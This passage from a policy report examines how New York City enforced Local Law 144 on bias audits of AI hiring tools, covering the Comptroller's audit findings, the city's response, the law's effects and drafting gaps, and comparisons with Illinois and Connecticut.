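The department relied mainly on complaints. To test how well complaints reached it, the auditors called 311, the city's telephone line for public services, with complaints about hiring tools. Three quarters of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if every call had reached the department, it would have received few complaints, because an applicant who receives no notice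 has no obvious way of knowing that an employer used a tool.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality and independence of the bias audits, the data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has proved these violations, and one company could account for several, but a few borderline cases would not explain such a large gap. The department had a workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it seldom used either.

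The choice of companies was a further weakness. The department took the 32 companies from lists that Cornell University and the ACLU had compiled of employers with published audits. All 32 had at least tried to comply, so even a perfect review would have missed every employer that should have published an audit and hadn't.

Six months earlier, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, had told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach".

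In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it hadn't looked where such evidence would be, and most of the auditors' test complaints never reached it. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, stronger reviews of bias audits and more use of the technology office. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to set up ways of finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. These refusals matter more than most of the promises, because the department will still depend on complaints from people who don't know they have grounds to complain.

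Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' study and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement. Their account of the main findings agrees with the one from DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers.

The department has changed since then. Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner early in 2026. WilmerHale, another law firm, reports in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the mayor has increased the department's budget and staff, and that it now has a division for research and data analysis. The firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. In October, Levine stressed the enforcement of existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. The department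 is therefore better equipped to enforce Local Law 144 than it was during the Comptroller's audit, but more staff will help only if some of them look for employers that have published nothing. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

### What the law achieved

Local Law 144 put figures about commercial hiring tools on public record and created work for a new group of auditors. Outsiders could find the random scores and missing applicants only because the law required those figures to be published. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that the law also led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, before the city had enforced it. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because the recruiters who read their applications instead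 may be more or less biased than the tools, and nobody has to audit the recruiters. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination.

### Failures of drafting

Many of the failures came from choices that the City Council or the department made and could reverse. They let employers decide privately whether a tool was covered, set up no public register, and allowed audits with almost none of the employer's own data. They chose the median as the cut-off for scores, regardless of the cut-off the employer used, and attached no consequence to a bad result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register a compliant audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool. This would make a missing audit much easier to act on, provided employers also had to register the tools they considered exempt.

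The law sets no pass mark, so it depends on other laws to deal with any discrimination that an audit reveals. That support is weakening at the federal level. Burrows (2026), who used to chair the federal agency that enforces "disparate impact" protections, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking them. These protections cover practices that put a group at an unfair disadvantage, even if nobody intended it.

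Other states have not copied New York's audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, explain that Illinois has banned the use of AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to give notice of their tools but not to audit them. Its courts may consider an employer's tests for bias when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test properly, unlike a duty to publish results whatever they show, but it leaves applicants with no figures to read.

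### Limits that better drafting would not remove

Other problems would affect any audit that compares selection rates. Some applicants will always decline to state their race or sex. Small groups produce unstable ratios, although several years of data would help. An audit of one tool also leaves out the rest of the hiring process. A tool might select men and women at equal rates, and a manager might then interview mostly men.

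The most basic limit is that an impact ratio doesn't measure whether a tool picks people who can do the job. Software that chose applicants by coin toss would be useless, but its ratios would be close to 1 in any large sample. Burrows argues that any screening method should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. An employer can partly check this by comparing the scores of the people it hired with their later performance. But it never sees how the people it rejected would have done, so it could keep rejecting good applicants for years without finding out.
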